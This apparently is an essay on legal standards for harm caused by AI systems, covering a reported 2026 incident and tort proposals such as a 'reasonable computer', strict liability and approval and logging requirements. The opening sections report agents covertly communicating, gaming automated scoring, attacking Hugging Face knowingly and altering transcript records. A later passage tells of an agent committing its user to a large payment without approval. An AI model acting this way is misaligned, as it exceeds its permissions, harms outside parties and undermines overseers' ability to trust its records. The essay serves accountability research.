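In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

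METR found from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported that their goal was to steal test solutions. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. On its face, this is clearer evidence of knowing wrongdoing than anything in the Claude transcripts.

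METR could not test that reading by resampling, because it had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it. That may be a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it also made the most important source of evidence unavailable. METR had to rely on stated reasons throughout, as Anthropic largely had in its first judgment of Mythos 5.

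OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Its agents had used improvised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Leaving out those events resembles the moment-of-threat rule that the Supreme Court rejected in Barnes v. Felix. If OpenAI's staff knew about the message boards in May, for instance, the July attack was much easier to foresee.

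METR had agreed to answer seven set questions, which covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Those omitted topics were the most likely to show what OpenAI could have done differently. OpenAI added the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed. The answer was useful. The test had contributed, because roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

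The investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need more than 70 working years to read them all, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also estimate that agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but laws on what a machine must record are of limited use if the machine can change the record.

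OpenAI deserves some credit. It had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them over a thousand more transcripts. It could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

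### The inquiry into the Claude incidents

Anthropic has promised METR better terms. The agreement it announced in September covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In July Anthropic had also spoken of letting METR query the models, which would allow METR to repeat the resampling. METR's other recent work shows how much such terms vary:

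| METR's inquiry | What it could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Transcripts and messages, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's own research | Confidential internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
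| The four Claude incidents | Wide-ranging records and staff | Not stated in the September announcement |

The second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the third from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw a great deal in the research inquiry, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust, so broad access does not guarantee that the public can check the result.

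The Claude inquiry was initially planned to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. If it began when Anthropic announced it, those eight weeks ended in early November. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. On 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report on the incidents.

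## Should a machine be held to a human standard, a higher one, or none

Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with its other models and suggested that a human tester would have noticed the danger, but no law required either comparison. Several legal scholars have proposed a standard for machines. Most of them write about tort law, the part of civil law that decides when someone who injures another person has to pay for the harm.

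### The reasonable computer

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) starts from a difference in how American law treats people and machines. A crane operator who misjudges where to lower a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by is liable only if he was careless. If a computer runs the crane and makes the same mistake, the law treats the crane as a defective product, and its supplier is strictly liable, meaning the supplier must pay however careful it was. This gives a business a reason to keep the human operator even if the computer would hurt fewer people.

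Abbott would therefore let a supplier prove that its computer is safer on average than a person. The supplier would then be liable only when the computer did something a reasonable person would not have done. The court would examine what the machine did, not how engineers designed it. If victims showed that the machine was more dangerous than people, the supplier would again be strictly liable.

Abbott's main argument is that replacing human drivers with computers can save more lives than improving computers that are already safer. If a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, a computer causes one per billion, and each drives ten billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would cut it to 20. Abbott therefore accepts a rule that weakens the incentive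 to improve the computer if it encourages people to switch.

The same figures suggest that strict liability would do little to delay the switch. If people are careless in 60% of the fatal crashes they cause, ten billion miles of human driving would lead to 60 payouts. The same distance driven by the computer would lead to ten, even if its supplier paid for every fatal crash it caused. Strict liability puts a machine at a disadvantage only if it is not much safer than a person, which is when switching sooner has the least benefit.

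The gap between the two kinds of liability may also be smaller than Abbott assumes. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes that "strict" products liability removes the need to show blame. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the designer was careless.

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would also judge people by what a computer would have done. He imagines a driver going 40 mph when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. A self-driving car would stop in about 100 feet. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 88 feet before braking and, with hard braking, need about 75 more to stop. The driver would hit the child and, under Abbott's standard, be liable even though their reaction time was normal for a person.

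Courts already apply a similar rule to people with below-average abilities, though it sounds harsh. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard for a defendant who lacked normal intelligence. An American court later held a 77-year-old with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott argues that average drivers will eventually be in that man's position, and that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving. Under his proposal, people could still choose to drive but would bear the financial risk, except where no computer driver was available or one cost too much.

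Most people can meet the present standard for drivers, but a standard that nobody can meet would not guide anyone's driving. It would work more like a charge for choosing to drive. The reasoning behind it would also be hard to limit to roads. If applied to police officers, it would end the allowance for split-second judgments under Graham v. Connor wherever a department could have sent a robot.

Under a less radical version, a driver would be liable if a reasonable person would have let the computer drive. Abbott rejects this because of cases such as black ice. Suppose the computer is generally ten times safer than a person but only half as safe on ice, and a careful driver skids. She would be liable for not using a computer that would probably have done worse. Abbott's own test avoids that result, provided someone can show what the computer would have done on that patch of ice.

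### A standard for algorithms

The law treats the same wrong diagnosis differently depending on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard to remove such anomalies. Courts would ask whether the algorithm's decision was reasonable, as they do with people, but would adjust the test for the different strengths and weaknesses of algorithms. An earlier paper, *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019), examines how to distinguish "thinking algorithms" from ordinary products.

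The Cruise collision suggests that judging an algorithm separately from its programmer can change the outcome of a case. This counts against the objection, which Chagal-Feferkorn takes up, that separate judgment may be pointless. If Cruise's engineers had tested their rule for side impacts thoroughly and could not have foreseen that the sensors would detect only the woman's raised leg, they would have done nothing wrong. But no competent driver would have dragged her along the road, so she would win only if the court judged the algorithm itself. The company would then have to pay although none of its staff was careless, which makes the proposal close to strict liability in such cases.

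In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) thinks that a human benchmark is too low for machines and that there are often too few algorithms to use one another as a benchmark. He would call an algorithm negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. This standard rises without new legislation as safer machines do more of the activity. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and existing self-driving cars cause one. When self-driving cars cover half of all miles, the combined rate is 2.5, so a new system that causes two injuries per million miles passes. When they cover 90%, the combined rate is 1.3 and the same system fails.

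Once machines do nearly all the driving, a standard based on the average injury rate would make any system with a worse rate negligent, however safe it is. If two fleets cover the same distance and cause 1.0 and 1.1 injuries per million miles, the second is negligent. A company could also improve its rate by keeping its cars off icy roads, without making them any better at driving.

### One rule used ten million times

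Diamantis judges a machine by its record, whereas Abbott judges it by what it did on one occasion. The difference matters because every copy of a machine applies the same rule.

A decision rule can be unreasonable even when each decision it makes looks reasonable. Suppose a fleet uses a braking rule ten million times a year, and the rule makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, so it makes 10,000 mistakes. Suppose also that each mistake does $1,000 of harm on average, and that an improvement costing $2 million would prevent half of them in the first year. A court that looks at one mistake may see nothing wrong, since the chance of an error was one in a thousand and a competent human might have erred more often. The improvement would have reduced the expected harm from that one use by only 50 cents. Over the year, though, it would prevent $5 million of harm, so the company should have made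 it.

This is a good reason to judge design and testing as well as the act. Counting the mistakes is not enough, because most may occur in one situation. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 happen when a child steps out from between queuing cars, and this situation accounts for one in a thousand uses of the rule. The rule is then wrong 90% of the time in that situation and about 0.01% of the time otherwise. In 3,000 random tests the company would expect about three failures. An engineer who looked only at the error rate would pass the rule, but examining the failures might reveal that most involved a hidden child. A court reviewing the tests should therefore ask how many failures there were and what the company did with them.

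Abbott imagines a similar case, in which self-driving cars have fewer collisions than people overall but are worse at avoiding white cars. He would still apply the more lenient negligence standard to a crash with a white car, because fewer collisions in total is better. But in his scheme the overall collision rate only determines which standard applies. The court would then judge the act itself, and Abbott expects the supplier to be liable where its machine does worse than a reasonable person would have. Diamantis's test seems to consider only the overall rate, so the owner of the white car would lose.

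What that victim loses is easier to see if we replace the white cars with people in wheelchairs. They would face a higher risk so that everyone else could face a lower one, and they would receive no compensation when the machine hit them. The company would also have less reason to find out why the machine kept hitting them, because its overall record looked good. A victim should be able to argue that the machine could and should have acted differently on that occasion, regardless of how it acted on the other 9,999,999.

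### Agents without intentions

Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended, and those tests are hard to apply to a machine. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid the problem by using objective standards. They argue that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that the real dispute is always between people. When a human's liability would depend on having acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead consider whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. They would also hold anyone who uses a machine for work that carries a higher standard, such as financial advice given under a duty of loyalty, to that same standard, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program.

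Their best argument concerns why some laws look into the defendant's mind at all. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Otherwise, fear of being sued would discourage people from saying true and useful things. A program has no liberty to protect and is not afraid of lawsuits, so this reason for leniency does not apply to it. (The usual allowance for an officer's fear fails for much the same reason.)

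The main reply is that liability can discourage the company behind the program. Suppose a chatbot falsely reports that a senator committed a crime. A newspaper reporter who carelessly made the same mistake would escape liability, but the chatbot's designers could be liable, and they might respond by making it refuse all questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of listeners but reply that the law does not protect a malicious speaker just because people want to listen, which does not quite answer the worry about careless mistakes. In this case, their rule would make a company more liable for a machine than for an employee, the opposite of Abbott's early rule.

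An objective standard works better for trading software. The majority's rule in Quoine v B2C2 could reward a firm for not testing a self-taught program. An objective standard removes that advantage because a court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested the program.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts use a list of factors to decide, for particular legal purposes, whether to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person. They cite experiments in which agents persist with goals and form strategies that nobody gave them. Their approach would let a court distinguish an agent that planned a deception from one that made a slip, a difference that Ayres and Balkin's approach could obscure. But Anthropic could not say with confidence what Mythos 5 believed, and most courts would have far less evidence. Evidence of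 an agent's apparent intentions therefore seems better used to show what its makers should have foreseen than to decide whether a victim is compensated.

### Strict liability

A simpler solution is strict liability, which makes the company pay for the harm its machine causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, prefers this for some cases. As Abbott summarises his argument, injuries that nobody can trace to a defect in design, manufacturing or programming may need different rules. Strict liability would help these victims, who would otherwise have to prove a defect that even the engineers cannot find.

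It also largely solves the problem of the rule used ten million times. If the company had to pay $10 million a year for all 10,000 mistakes, it would buy the $2 million improvement without a court telling it to. This works only if victims notice that a machine harmed them and make a claim. *Liability for Robots* (2021) combines this incentive with ordinary negligence. The robot's operator and the potential victim would both have to take care, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which neither was negligent.

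Another argument is based on fairness. According to *Just Strict Liability*, people owe one another a kind of attention that a machine cannot give, so someone who hands the job to a machine wrongs the people it injures, even if the decision was reasonable. This is hard to accept if the machine injures far fewer people, since most pedestrians would rather not be hit than receive a human driver's attention. The argument is more persuasive as a reason for the company to pay, because the company chose the machine and profits from it, and the pedestrian had no say.

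The proposals can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a self-driving car hits the child in Abbott's example. A reasonable human driver would also have hit the child, but most rival self-driving cars would have stopped in time. Suppose also that the car's overall record is better than the combined record of all drivers, human and machine.

| Approach | What the court asks | Result |
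|---|---|---|
| Abbott, while people are the benchmark | Would a reasonable person have avoided the child? | The company does not pay |
| Abbott, once computers are the benchmark | Would a reasonable computer have avoided the child? | The company pays |
| Diamantis | Does the system injure people more often than all drivers combined? | The company does not pay |
| Ayres and Balkin | Did the company take reasonable care in design, training and use? | It depends on whether it could have matched its rivals at reasonable cost |
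| Strict liability for all harm caused | Did the car cause the injury? | The company pays |

Strict liability settles who pays, but not whether a regulator should take the cars off the road or a military court should punish a commander. When two cars collide, someone still has to decide which one caused the crash, often by asking which one drove badly.

Lawmakers have not agreed on an approach. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes. In Britain, a legal taskforce consulted until February 2026 on a draft statement about harm caused by AI. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the draft starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law and considers whether a person can be liable without fault. The American Law Institute, whose summaries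 of the law influence American courts, approved a similar project in October 2024, according to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### Decisions that some would forbid

Compensation is a poor answer when a machine decides to kill someone. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand that decision to a machine, however well it performs. In his view, the law on lethal force presupposes that a human being will weigh the evidence and judge whether the particular killing is justified, much as a trial presupposes a human judge.

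The main reply is that a ban could lead to more innocent people being killed. Heller expects that machines would shoot fewer of them than frightened soldiers do. Asaro's argument does not depend on error rates, so improving the machines would not refute it. The disagreement is about whether people have a right to a human decision as well as a right not to be killed by mistake.

That right seems most plausible in cases like the Dallas standoff, where the police had hours to decide and the target was a man they could talk to. It has little force when a Patriot battery fires at an incoming missile with nobody inside. Requiring a human decision also achieves little if the human only approves a list. At Minab a person seems to have approved the strike, but there is no public evidence that anyone gave the building the kind of attention Asaro has in mind.

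### Proposals for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents rely less on comparison with a human. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

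Yao would call a system reasonable if its developers had built in four protections. The system must get a person's approval before any high-risk act, such as an irreversible one or one that affects outsiders. It must show how uncertain its advice is. During long tasks, it must keep checking that it is still doing what the user wanted. Whoever controls the logging must keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and a court could hold missing logs against them. This treatment of missing logs is stricter than the American federal rule on lost evidence, which does not cover records that a company never made.

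To allocate blame, a court would use the log to find the step that caused the harm. If the agent was pursuing the user's goal by means the user had not approved, as in Davos, the court would ask who controlled those means. The developer may be liable if the agent could commit its user to large payments without asking. If the agent had adopted a new goal of its own, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable. In California, a 2025 law bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

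This standard is attractive because a jury doesn't need to understand machine learning to check whether an approval step existed. But an approval step can exist and do no good. A user who gets 50 approval requests a day will soon accept them without reading them, and a car about to hit a child has no time to wait for approval. Mythos 5 shows that it also matters what triggers the request. Requiring approval before the model published the harmful package could have prevented most of the damage, and the delay would have done almost no harm. But if the model had decided when to request approval, the protection would probably have failed, because the model mostly described the outside world as simulated, so separate software would have had to trigger the request.

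*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. This gives clear guidance on hacking a company or forging a document, but less on negligence, because the law there is a duty to act reasonably and the agent would still need to know what counts as reasonable.

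*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) treats this question as a research problem and argues that developers should make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal. Training could, however, reward a model for sounding reasonable even when its decisions are not. Mythos 5 gave a reason for nearly everything it did, but many of the reasons were bad.

### How people blame machines

Jurors and officials will have to apply whatever standard lawmakers choose, and people judge machines and humans differently. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people often prefer human decision-makers to algorithms even though the algorithms generally perform better. Other experiments test whom people blame after a decision rather than whom they trust to make it.

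In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described dozens of situations to Americans, telling some that a person had acted and others that a machine had. In one, a town faces a tsunami and the decision-maker gambles on evacuating everyone instead of saving half for certain. When the gamble failed, people judged the machine more harshly than the human. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

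If jurors do the same, the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found could be a bigger problem for machines than for people, because a machine has no good intentions to offset a bad outcome.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues also found that when a self-driving car was in a crash that was not its fault, people held its maker more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. The self-driving car's novelty drew people's attention, so they were more likely to imagine ways it could have avoided the crash. Imagining alternatives is a proper part of a reasonableness test, but it is a mistake to do so for only one of the two vehicles.

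People sometimes blame a machine less than a human for the same accident. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made a mistake, people blamed the one that did. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation in such cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better. The finding also lends some support to Bo's fear that courts will blame whoever was nearest when a military system makes an error.

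Participants read brief hypothetical cases and did not hear opposing lawyers or deliberate as a jury does, so their responses are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. Courts could test for the problem cheaply by giving mock jurors the same speeds, distances and timings, with and without telling them that a computer was driving. If the verdicts differed, the court could have an expert panel assess the driving before learning whether a person or a computer was in control.
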